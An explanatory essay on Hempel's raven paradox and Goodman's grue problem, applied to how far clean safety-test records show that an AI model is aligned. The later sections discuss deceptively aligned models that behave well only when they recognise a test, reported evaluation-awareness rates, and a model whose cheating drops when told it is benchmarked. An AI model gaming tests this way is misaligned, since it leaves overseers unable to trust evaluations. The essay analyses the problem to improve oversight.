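# Hempel's raven paradox, Goodman's grue, and what counts as evidence that an AI is aligned

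## What are the raven paradox and the grue problem?

The raven paradox and the grue problem are two puzzles in the philosophy of science about how observations support general claims. Carl Hempel developed the raven paradox in the 1930s and 1940s. It shows that two principles about evidence, each of which seems reasonable, together imply that a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the late 1940s. He used it to show that, under one simple rule of evidence, the same green emeralds support both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

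People who build and test AI models face a practical question of this kind. After watching a model behave well thousands of times, they want to know whether the record shows that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend, including in situations where nobody trained or tested it. The model could instead be deceptively aligned, which means that it behaves well in training or testing because doing so serves a different goal that it has. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes how this might happen. A model that expects developers to shut it down if it reveals its goal could behave perfectly through testing and most of its deployment, until it had an opportunity to act on that goal. Until then, its record could look just like that of an aligned model. The post discusses Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which researchers deliberately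 trained models to deceive, to see whether safety training would remove the behaviour.

### The raven paradox

Philosophers now usually say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, even slightly, so "confirm" is much weaker than "prove". In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, Hempel (1945) did not use probabilities. He wanted a yes-or-no test for whether evidence supports a hypothesis, based on logical form alone, as the rules of deduction are.

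Hempel began with an idea from the French philosopher Jean Nicod. Under Nicod's condition, something that is both F and G confirms "all Fs are G", and an F that is not G counts against it. Hempel added that something that is not F is neutral. So a black raven confirms "all ravens are black", and a shoe of any colour has no bearing on it. The condition runs into trouble when someone rewords the hypothesis as "all non-black things are non-ravens".

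| Object | "All ravens are black" | "All non-black things are non-ravens" |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | confirms | neutral |
| Non-black raven | disconfirms | disconfirms |
| Black thing, not a raven | neutral | neutral |
| Non-black thing, not a raven | neutral | confirms |

The two sentences have the same content, since each rules out only ravens that are not black. Yet the verdicts in the first and last rows of the table change with the wording. Hempel concluded that any acceptable account must meet the equivalence condition: whatever confirms a hypothesis confirms every logically equivalent hypothesis. A better argument for this than the oddity of the table was his point that scientists deduce predictions from hypotheses, and a valid deduction stays valid when a premise is replaced by an equivalent one. Without the equivalence condition, a scientist might have good grounds for basing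 a prediction on one wording of a law and no grounds for basing it on another.

That rules out Nicod's idea as a complete account of confirmation, because it misses cases. It could still be right about the cases it does pick out, and for simple claims such as the one about ravens Hempel thought it plainly was. Fitelson (2006), in *The Paradox of Confirmation*, sets out what follows in three steps, which run like this for a white shoe:

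1. The shoe is neither black nor a raven, so by Nicod's condition it confirms "all non-black things are non-ravens".
2. "All non-black things are non-ravens" is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black".
3. By the equivalence condition, the shoe confirms "all ravens are black".

The white shoe is a later illustration, also used in Sprenger's *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* (2020). Hempel's own examples were a red pencil, a green leaf and a yellow cow. Hempel also showed that "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "anything that is or is not a raven is either not a raven or black". Everything either is or is not a raven, so by the same reasoning everything except a non-black raven confirms the hypothesis, including every non-raven and every black object.

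One response to the paradox is that the hypothesis is only about ravens, so shoes fall outside its scope. Hempel considered writing this restriction into the hypothesis but rejected the idea, using the example of the law that all sodium salts burn yellow. A chemist who holds an unidentified substance in a flame and sees no yellow can conclude that it contains no sodium salt. The chemist is applying the law to something that is not a sodium salt, which would be impossible if the law covered only sodium salts.

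Hempel replied that the conclusion is true and that the air of paradox is a "psychological illusion". Suppose somebody holds a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame, sees no yellow, and offers this as support for the law that sodium salts burn yellow. The observation seems worthless as evidence. But suppose the experimenter does not know what the substance is, sees no yellow, and later finds that it contains no sodium salt. That does seem to support the law, because the law could have failed and did not. The only difference is that in the first case everyone already knew that ice contains no sodium salt, so neither colour of flame could have counted against the law. People who dismiss a white shoe as evidence that all ravens are black are likewise relying on their prior knowledge that it is a shoe. Hempel credited the basic idea of this reply to Goodman.

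In Sprenger's version, an observer sees a grey bird that looks like a raven, and a genetic analysis then shows that it is a crow. The bird could have refuted the hypothesis that all ravens are black, so the result seems to support that hypothesis, even though the bird is just another non-black non-raven.

The reply is persuasive, but Hempel's formal theory of confirmation contradicts it. According to the reply, finding that an unknown object is a non-black non-raven confirms the hypothesis, but finding that an object *already known* to be a non-raven is non-black does not. Fitelson points out that Hempel's theory cannot treat these cases differently. In the theory, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the evidence and the background knowledge together entail what the hypothesis implies about the objects in the evidence, here "if this thing is a raven, it is black". Anything that is not a raven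 satisfies that statement automatically. Adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid, so already knowing that the thing is a shoe cannot remove the confirmation. According to Fitelson, nobody had noted the contradiction in print before a 2006 paper that he wrote with Jim Hawthorne. He keeps Hempel's explanation of the paradox but gives up the formal theory.

### Grue

Goodman's puzzle arises even with observations that everyone accepts as good evidence, such as black ravens for the claim that all ravens are black. Given a fixed date *t*, an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. An object is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before *t*, or green and not examined before *t*.

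Under Goodman's definition, nothing changes colour. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year and found green is grue, and it stays green. Blog posts often use a looser definition. Astral Codex Ten, for example, defines grue as green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, so a grue blade of grass would turn blue overnight. The looser version is easier to picture, but unlike Goodman's, it implies that examining the same emerald again after the date would show whether it was green or grue. Under both definitions, everything people see before the date fits "green" and "grue" equally well.

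Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, compares the two inferences. Someone examines a thousand emeralds before *t*, finds that every one is green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. Each of the thousand is also grue, because it is green and was examined before *t*, so by the same rule all emeralds are grue. But an emerald that nobody examines before *t* must be green if the first conclusion is true and blue if the second is. The rule that instances confirm a generalisation therefore supports two incompatible predictions from the same stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* notes that a suitable choice of odd concepts would let the same method confirm virtually anything. The entry compares the problem to drawing a curve through points on a graph, where many different curves pass through all the points, however many there are.

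The obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition, while "green" is a plain description. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words could correctly define "green" only by mentioning a date. For them, an object is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* concludes that the two vocabularies are symmetrical in all their syntactic and semantic properties, so no rule based on those properties can admit one pair and exclude the other. Banning every term that mentions a time would also exclude useful scientific concepts, such as "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" in cosmology.

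A more promising objection is that whether an emerald is grue, unlike whether it is green, depends on when somebody examined it. Speaks lists this among the possible replies, as part of the idea that induction works only for properties that are in some sense natural. This gives a reason to prefer green, but the reason concerns what the world is like, and Hempel wanted a test based only on logical form.

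Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. He argued that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because "green" is better entrenched. People have made many predictions using "green", or other words that apply to the same things, and almost none using "grue". When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some support, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and if better entrenched hypotheses override all its rivals. Goodman's theory gives no way to choose between equally well entrenched rivals.

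Goodman's entrenchment rule describes how people choose predicates, but it may not show that they choose well. If a community had always used "grue" to make predictions, "grue" would be its entrenched word, and by Goodman's rule its members should expect blue emeralds. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an older journal article put online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, argues that the theory fails as a solution. Goodman accepted that projectibility depends largely on the language people have used to describe the world.

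### Priors, posteriors and likelihood ratios

Most current discussion of both puzzles is Bayesian, meaning it treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. The new odds between the two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

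Suppose a geologist has three hypotheses about emeralds: all are green, all are grue, or they come in mixed colours, with each stone having an even chance of being green. The geologist then examines ten emeralds before *t*, and all ten are green.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of ten green stones | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All green | 50% | 1 | 97.9% |
| All grue | 1% | 1 | 2.0% |
| Mixed colours | 49% | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |

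The likelihood ratio of "all green" to "mixed colours" is 1,024, so ten stones nearly eliminate the mixed hypothesis. The likelihood ratio of "all green" to "all grue" is exactly 1, so the odds between them are still 50 to 1, and a million more green stones examined before *t* would not change that. Both hypotheses are more probable than they were because they gained the probability that the mixed hypothesis lost.

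According to Sprenger, the usual Bayesian response to grue is that the evidence confirms both hypotheses but, on many measures of support, supports the initially more plausible one more strongly. Here "all green" gains about 48 percentage points and "all grue" gains one. That advantage comes entirely from the priors, which the rules of Bayesian inference do not determine. The priors have to come from theory, earlier observations or scientific judgement.

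The same vocabulary repairs Hempel's reply about the ravens. When we know nothing about an object, learning that it is a non-black non-raven supports the hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability above its prior. When we already know the object is a shoe, we start from the probability *given that it is not a raven*, and seeing the shoe's colour may not raise that probability. Fitelson argues that Hempel was trying to draw this distinction. It doesn't settle how much an unknown white shoe supports the hypothesis, if at all. I. J. Good's work on that question showed that even a black raven can sometimes count against the hypothesis.

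Some philosophers think the two puzzles have a common root. W. V. Quine restricted Nicod's condition to natural kinds, which would exclude "non-black", "non-raven" and "grue" alike. Boyce argues in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes* that grue does no more damage to Hempel's theory than the ravens do. The puzzles still raise different questions about evidence. The raven paradox concerns how much an observation supports a single hypothesis, so an investigator who doubts the value of observing shoes can examine ravens instead. The grue problem concerns rival hypotheses that the observations cannot distinguish, so collecting more emeralds before the date does not help. The investigator has to examine new emeralds after the date or find a reason from outside the collection to give "all grue" a low prior.

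## When does seeing a black raven, or a white shoe, support the rule?

The most common Bayesian answer to the raven paradox accepts Hempel's conclusion that a white shoe confirms "all ravens are black", but adds that the support is so weak that people mistake it for none. The statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known version in 1960. *Black ravens and red herrings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out his assumptions. The universe holds a known number of objects, including known numbers of ravens and black things, and an observer is equally likely to come across any object. The hypotheses differ only in how many of the ravens are not black.

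### The standard solution in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are ravens and 900,000 are not black. Hypothesis H is that all the ravens are black, and the rival hypothesis is that 50 of them are not. The totals are the same under both hypotheses, so the number of non-black objects that are not ravens is 900,000 if H is true and 899,950 if the rival is true.

| Object drawn at random | Number if H is true | Number if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio for H |
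|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Non-black raven | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Non-black non-raven | 900,000 | 899,950 | 1.00006 |
| Black non-raven | 99,900 | 99,950 | 0.9995 |

An observer who starts out 50% confident in H becomes 67% confident after drawing a black raven. Drawing a white shoe instead raises the observer's confidence to 50.0014%. Defenders of the standard solution seldom mention that drawing a black shoe lowers it slightly below 50%.

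These results depend on knowing both totals. Pawitan (2022) reports in *A nonBayesian view of Hempel's paradox of the ravens* that Good first wrote that his conclusion did not need this assumption and corrected himself in 1961, but that the correction never became as well known as the original paper.

### How the observer found the object

Several LessWrong readers objected to Good's solution in the comments on *Black ravens and red herrings*. One pointed out that the evidence from a green apple, the post's example of a non-black non-raven, depends on how the apple was found. If somebody went looking for a non-black object and it turned out to be an apple, the rule has survived a test. If they went looking for a non-raven, or just for an object, they have probably learned very little about ravens. Another commenter called the idea of drawing objects at random nonsensical, since people see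 ravens mostly when outdoors looking at the sky, and white ravens might all live on one island.

The example shows how much the method matters:

- **Drawing from the ravens.** The bird is certain to be black under H and has an even chance of being black under the rival. A black one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.
- **Drawing from the non-black things.** The object is certain to be a non-raven under H. Under the rival it has a 1 in 18,000 chance of being a raven, so a non-raven has a likelihood ratio of 1.00006. This is a real test of H, but a very weak one.
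- **Drawing from known non-ravens.** Nothing the observer draws could refute H. Even so, a non-black object still has a likelihood ratio of 1.00006, because with both totals known, non-black non-ravens are slightly more common if H is true.

The support in the last case comes entirely from an assumed link between the colours of ravens and the colours of everything else. Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, notes that drawing a non-black object from the non-ravens is neutral evidence if the chance of doing so does not depend on H. For instance, if 900,000 of the non-ravens are non-black whichever hypothesis is true, the ratio is exactly 1. Hempel wanted this result when he said that the colour of something already known to be a shoe is no evidence about ravens.

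Pawitan replaces the birds with people, which makes the sampling methods easier to tell apart. "All old people are vaccinated" is equivalent to "all unvaccinated people are young". If a researcher takes 10,000 names from a list of unvaccinated people and finds that every one is young, that is strong evidence that the old are vaccinated. If the researcher instead takes 10,000 names from a list of young people and finds that none is vaccinated, the result has no bearing on the old, even though this sample also consists of 10,000 unvaccinated young people. When names are drawn from the whole population, Pawitan finds that an unvaccinated young person supports the claim only if the researcher already knows how many people are old and how many are vaccinated.

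Ornithologists choose which ravens to examine rather than sampling at random from all objects, or even from all ravens. *Resolving the Raven Paradox* observes that a sensible researcher who knows that many Arctic animals are white will look for Arctic ravens rather than more black British ones. Random sampling also cannot include ravens that are long dead or not yet hatched, although the rule covers them too. Instead of random sampling, the paper proposes listing the conditions that might plausibly produce a non-black raven and checking ravens from each. Anyone choosing tests for an AI model faces a similar decision about where to look.

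### When a black raven counts against the rule

Good's *The White Shoe is a Red Herring* (1967) challenged Nicod's condition itself. Suppose we know we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven.

The chance of drawing a black raven is 100 in 1,000,100 in the first world and 1,000 in 1,001,001 in the second. Drawing one therefore favours the world with the white raven by about 10 to 1, because ravens of any kind are much more common there. The effect disappears if we draw from the ravens alone. A black raven is then certain in the first world and has a chance of 1,000 in 1,001 in the second, so it supports the rule, though only by a factor of 1.001. Rinard, in *A New Bayesian Solution to the Paradox of the Ravens*,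 defends a version of Nicod's condition restricted to such cases, in which finding that an object is G confirms "all Fs are G" if we know only that the object was drawn at random from the Fs.

Hempel replied in *The White Shoe* (1967) that Good's example did not count against his position, because he had meant Nicod's condition to apply when the observer has no background information, and Good's observer knows a great deal about the two possible worlds. Good answered in 1968 by imagining an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who understands logic and probability but has never seen anything. The baby thinks it very unlikely that ravens exist, and therefore very likely that all ravens are black, since the rule is true if there are none. Seeing a black raven would show the baby that ravens exist, and since they might come in several colours, its confidence in the rule would fall.

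Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, accept the two-worlds example as decisive but call the second argument, about the baby, "rather lame". A rigorous version of that argument needed a theory of what probabilities someone should have before learning anything, and Good didn't have one. Fitelson and Hawthorne credit the philosopher Patrick Maher, who did, with finally producing a counterexample in 2004.

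### Doing without the independence assumptions

The standard solution usually rests on three assumptions about an object drawn at random:

1. It is much more likely to be non-black than to be a raven.
2. Learning that H is true would not change the probability that it is a raven.
3. Learning that H is true would not change the probability that it is non-black.

Good's known totals guarantee the second and third assumptions. Nobody knows the real totals, so Bayesians who want to apply the solution to the actual world have to defend both some other way.

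Vranas concentrates on the third, and finds that its users almost never argue for it. The posterior probability of H, after a non-black non-raven, equals its prior multiplied by two factors:

- P(non-black | H) ÷ P(non-black)
- 1 ÷ P(non-raven | non-black)

The second factor is always slightly above 1, because hardly any non-black things are ravens. The first factor equals 1 if the third assumption holds, but if the first factor is even slightly below 1, it can outweigh the second. Suppose the rival in the worked example implied 901,000 non-black things instead of 900,000. A white shoe would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.999, so it would count against H. Vranas concludes that a white shoe slightly confirms H only if the third assumption is very nearly true.

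The best defence Vranas found for the assumption is an analogy by James Woodward. Learning that all masses obey the inverse square law should not change anyone's estimate of how many masses there are. Vranas replies that somebody who rejects the assumption will deny the corresponding claim about black objects. He also finds fault with three attempts to refute the assumption. He concludes that a reasonable person may accept it but doesn't have to, which is a problem for anyone who says that a white shoe *should* raise everyone's confidence in the rule.

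Fitelson and Hawthorne avoid the problem by aiming for less. They ask only when a black raven supports H more than a non-black non-raven does. Their answer uses three quantities:

- *r* is how many times more likely a random object is to be non-black than to be a raven, if H is true.
- *q* is the same ratio if H is false.
- *p* is the probability that a raven is black, if H is false.

They prove that the black raven's likelihood ratio, divided by that of the non-black non-raven, equals (*q* − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (*p* × *r*). In the worked example, *q* and *r* are both 9,000 and *p* is 0.5, which gives 1.9999, the same as 2 ÷ 1.00006. Whenever *q* and *r* are equal, the black raven is better evidence as long as non-black things are more common than ravens. This would still hold if H made both ravens and non-black things ten times more likely to turn up.

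This covers a much wider range of beliefs than the standard solution, but the theorem is purely comparative. It allows black ravens to count against H, as long as white shoes count against it more. Rinard thinks Fitelson and Hawthorne are on the right track but do not explain the original intuition that black ravens are evidence and shoes are irrelevant. Ranking the two does not explain either part of that intuition.

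Rinard's own solution starts from the black shoes. Accepting H means setting the probability of drawing a non-black raven to zero. To keep the total for ravens unchanged, the probability of drawing a black raven must rise by the amount removed. To keep the total for non-black things unchanged, the probability of drawing a non-black non-raven must rise by the same amount. Both totals can stay the same only if black non-ravens lose that amount, which is why the table shows 50 fewer of them under H and why a black shoe counts against the rule. Rinard finds that as absurd as a white shoe counting in its favour. Vranas is less troubled, since he thinks Bayesians can call this effect minute too.

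Rinard keeps the second assumption and drops the third because of how people form estimates. Somebody estimating the number of black things would go through kinds of object, such as ravens, chairs and mushrooms, and ask how many of each are black. Learning that all ravens are black would raise the estimate. But nobody would estimate the number of ravens by going through the colours and asking how many black, white and red things are ravens. She attributes this difference to "raven" being a more natural kind than "black". She still thinks Quine was too strict in restricting Nicod's condition to natural kinds, because the restriction would prevent ravens from confirming "all ravens are non-white".

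In the worked example, Rinard's approach holds the colours of the non-ravens constant, at 900,000 non-black and 99,900 black under either hypothesis. Under the rival hypothesis, there are then 900,050 non-black things in total. A black raven drawn at random still has a likelihood ratio of 2, while a white or black shoe has a ratio of exactly 1.

A commenter on *Black ravens and red herrings* described someone who looks through a tiny hole in a box and sees only that the object inside is not black. This is slight evidence against H, because the object might be a non-black raven. Opening the box and finding a shoe rules out that possibility. With Rinard's numbers, the first step has a likelihood ratio of 900,000 to 900,050 and the second 900,050 to 900,000, so they cancel exactly.

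Rinard acknowledges that her results can fail given certain background knowledge. Suppose we know that all the ravens in temperate regions are black, and the only open question is whether some white birds in the Arctic are ravens or crows. Seeing a black raven is then no evidence about the rule, because there are equally many black ravens either way. Seeing a non-black non-raven supports the rule, because there are more of them if the Arctic birds are crows.

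### Do many tiny confirmations add up?

Fitelson and Hawthorne consider a case where 95% of ravens would be black if the rule were false. They calculate that 100 black ravens then give a likelihood ratio about 169 times higher than 100 non-black non-ravens do. But nobody sees the two in equal numbers, and Karmon (2026) argues in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?* that this undermines the standard solution. Each white shoe is such weak evidence because non-black things are assumed to vastly outnumber ravens, but that also means we see a vast number of non-black things.

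Karmon measures support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms add up over independent draws. If *x* is the ratio of black to non-black ravens when H is false, one black raven contributes log(1 + 1/*x*). The non-black non-ravens that an observer expects to see for each black raven together contribute about 1/(1 + *x*). In the worked example *x* is 1, so the figures are 0.69 and 0.5. For the non-ravens' share to be as low as 5%, *x* would have to be about one in 100 million, so the observer would have to be almost certain in advance that either all ravens are black or none are.

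To illustrate the problem, Karmon imagines a grandmother who has never seen a raven. If she is old enough, her lifetime of looking at non-black objects could give her better evidence about the colour of ravens than her grandchild has from seeing ravens.

The grandmother has also seen black shoes, however. Suppose H is true and an observer makes a million random draws, putting each object back before the next. The expected support is:

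| Objects | Expected number | Total log support for H |
|---|---|---|
| Black ravens | 100 | +69 |
| Non-black non-ravens | 900,000 | +50 |
| Black non-ravens | 99,900 | −50 |

The effects of the two kinds of non-raven almost exactly cancel. Together they contribute about 0.01, which multiplies the odds by only 1.01. With fixed totals, this happens whenever there are few possible non-black ravens compared with each kind of non-raven. Karmon grants in a footnote that black non-ravens disconfirm H and that their effect adds up too, but he leaves them out of the comparison. His argument shows that the non-black non-ravens, taken as a group, are not negligible, but not that his grandmother could learn the colour of ravens by looking at everything else, because her black shoes would cancel nearly all the support from her white ones.

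An observer who draws only from non-black things would keep the full 50. That support is enormous but not strange, because if the rival were true, we would expect 900,000 such draws to turn up a non-black raven about 50 times, and the observer has found none. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread made a similar point by describing someone who searches forest after forest for a non-black raven and finds trees, rocks, elk and some black ravens, but no raven of any other colour.

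Karmon concludes that a white shoe must give the rule no support, and that statistics alone cannot explain why. He notes that Rinard agrees about shoes, but he thinks her conclusion rests mainly on her claims about natural kinds and that the Bayesian part of her argument adds little.

### Solomonoff induction

All these disputes depend on what someone should believe before looking. Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, is a mathematical answer to that question. It treats everything an observer sees as a string of symbols and considers every computer program that could print such a string. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so adding one bit halves the weight. As observations arrive, the method discards programs whose output does not match and predicts the next symbol from the rest. No computer could carry this out in full, so it is an ideal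 that practical methods can only approximate.

The method can learn that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, show that if a computable process generates the observations and never produces a non-black raven, the probability of H approaches 1, though extremely slowly. But they also show that a black raven sometimes lowers it along the way. Their example uses a computer that gives nearly all the weight to three possible futures:

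| Future | Approximate weight | Is H true? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-black non-ravens forever | 1/2 | yes |
| Black ravens forever | 1/4 | yes |
| One black raven, then non-black ravens forever | 1/4 | no |

The probability of H starts at about 75%. If the first observation is a black raven, that rules out the first future, and the probability of H falls to about 50%. Good's baby reasoned similarly, because much of its confidence in the rule came from the possibility that there were no ravens.

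Leike and Hutter chose this computer to make the effect easy to see, but their theorems hold for any universal computer, meaning one that can run every program. In the basic version of the method, the probability of H falls infinitely often even along a computable sequence that never contains a non-black raven. One reason is that a program that has stopped printing will never print a non-black raven, so it counts towards H until the next observation eliminates it. If the method rescales its probabilities to leave those programs out, the probability of H falls only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's condition is at fault, not Solomonoff induction.

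## How much does passing safety tests support the claim that a model is aligned?

A clean test record supports the claim that a model is aligned only if an aligned model is more likely than a misaligned one to produce it. Suppose a new model passes 100 independent tests, and its developer had three hypotheses about it beforehand. An aligned model passes every test. An openly flawed model has a 5% chance of failing each test. A deceptive model recognises every test and behaves well in it. This example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

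| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 100 passes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Openly flawed | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Deceptive | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |

Passing the tests nearly rules out an openly flawed model. But it raises the probabilities that the model is aligned and that it is deceptive by the same factor, 1.66, so an aligned model remains five times as likely as a deceptive one. As with green and grue emeralds, more of the same evidence would not change this ratio.

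Suppose the deceptive model fails to recognise one test in ten, and misbehaves in 5% of those. Its chance of passing all 100 tests drops to 61%, and the posteriors become about 0.89 for aligned and 0.11 for deceptive. Deception is still slightly more probable than it was at the start, because the openly flawed model has become much less probable. But further tests now help, and after 1,000 clean ones the probability of deception would be about 0.001. The value of a long clean record therefore depends heavily on how often a deceptive model would misbehave in a test.

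### What a model can do and what it will do

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that behavioural tests are much better evidence about capabilities than about alignment. He defines a capabilities evaluation as a test of whether a model could do something if it tried, and an alignment evaluation as a test of whether it would try. A model might deliberately do badly on a capabilities test, but testers can train it on the task first, which should stop it from failing on purpose. This doesn't work for alignment evaluations, because a model that has been trained to behave well on the test shows only that it is able to behave well.

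Each kind of test still needs an assumption:

| Kind of test | What the testers must assume | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the model as it is | The model is not gaming the test | Capabilities or alignment |
| First train it by rewarding success at the task | The model is not avoiding successful actions so that there is nothing to reward | Capabilities |
| First train it on examples from the same source as the test | The model cannot steer how training changes it | Capabilities |

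Hubinger expects the assumption in the last row to hold until models are well beyond human ability. He worries most about the assumption in the first row, and points out that more tests of the same kind cannot support it. This is why the passes never changed the five-to-one odds in the worked example.

He also argues that a deceptive model wouldn't need to be good at spotting tests. It could treat every situation as a test unless it saw very strong evidence otherwise. Nearly all its mistakes would then be behaving well when nobody was testing it, which would do little to set back its goals. If so, the assumption that it slips in one test out of ten probably overstates how often it would slip.

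Hubinger is confident in capabilities tests, but *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, which concerns abilities rather than alignment, argues that behavioural evidence often cannot show *how* a language model performs a task. Psychologists can infer people's methods from their behaviour because they already know a lot about human minds, including how attention and memory affect performance. Researchers start with much less knowledge of language models. Hubinger and the paper both recommend looking inside the model, though Hubinger wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to reliably measure how well researchers understood one.

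Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, wishes that AI safety were more like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do. He names one of the obstacles after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while rivals were failing drug tests. Investigators later found that he had run a sophisticated doping programme. Likewise, if developers change a model's training and then see less deception, this may be because the model has become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

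The King Lear problem is that a model that behaves well under supervision may not behave well once it has power. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. Developers can modify or shut down a model during testing, and Karnofsky sees no straightforward way to test what it would do if they no longer could. This is partly a sampling problem, like trying to learn about old people by studying only young ones. The problem would remain even if the model had no secret plan during testing, because gaining power might change how it behaves.

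### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have begun to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts of AI systems at work came from tests or real use, drawing from a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. For each model, the researchers looked for the combination of up to five questions, from a pool of 20, that produced the best performance.

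They score each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did best in its family. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents.

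These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test gives a lower limit. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

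Models can also suspect a test without writing it down, so Anthropic has started to examine their internal activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioural transcripts. The rate was highest in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

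cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of that model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

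cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The likelihood ratio needs exactly that information. An aligned model may notice tests as often as a deceptive one does, so noticing alone does not separate them.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the effect directly in a task that tempts the model to cheat. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the purpose-built traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. The work covers cheating at tasks, not plans to escape control, and peralice calls it very tentative.

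Those rates show how much less evidence a test can provide when the model can recognise it. A model that cheats 7% of the time has a 48% chance of getting through ten runs without cheating, so ten clean runs are only about twice as likely from a model that never cheats. If the cheating rate were 34%, ten clean runs would be about 64 times as likely from a model that never cheats.

Researchers can also estimate the effect by suppressing a model's awareness of tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, doing this to Mythos Preview made it more likely to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. That is mildly reassuring about deception, if the researchers did suppress the model's awareness of tests and not something else.

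### Choosing a model by its tests

Test results can also lose value without any deception. When Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, critics on LessWrong noted that the company had run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide that training. If a developer adjusts a model until it passes and only then releases it, the released model will have passed whether it is aligned, is deceptive, or has learned to behave only in the cases the tests cover.

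The openly flawed model in the worked example has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests. A developer who tries 300 independent models of this kind has an 83% chance of finding at least one that passes. That chance would be lower for 300 snapshots from a single training run, because they resemble one another. Training towards the tests could raise the chance of a pass far more than luck alone.

Members of the team that assessed Claude Opus 4 replied that they had mostly searched for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, rather than training it against a fixed list. They had also reported some faults without trying hard to fix them. One of them granted that the same concern applies to the search itself if developers keep going until their best search finds nothing. Another thought that a deceptive model would probably have revealed its deception at some stage of its development, perhaps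 by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. That is a reason to expect something like the one-in-ten case, but it weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

Developers can protect some of the evidence by holding back a set of tests until the end. But if the model fails those tests and the developer makes changes and reruns them, they start to guide development too.

AI models also change faster than most things scientists study. A birdwatcher can spend years checking that swans are white because swans barely change in that time. AI companies replace their models within months and change the software around them, so a conclusion about "Claude" may be out of date by the time the testing ends. This limits what the record of older models shows about the next one, but it does not affect conclusions about one fixed model in one fixed setting.

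### Does good behaviour count against pessimistic theories?

Pessimists about alignment sometimes say that they expect AI to look great until there is a catastrophe. Optimists on LessWrong have objected that if one theory strongly predicts good behaviour and another allows almost anything before the disaster, good behaviour should raise the probability of the first theory. They add that theories of AI risk make many predictions about present-day models and should be judged by all of them.

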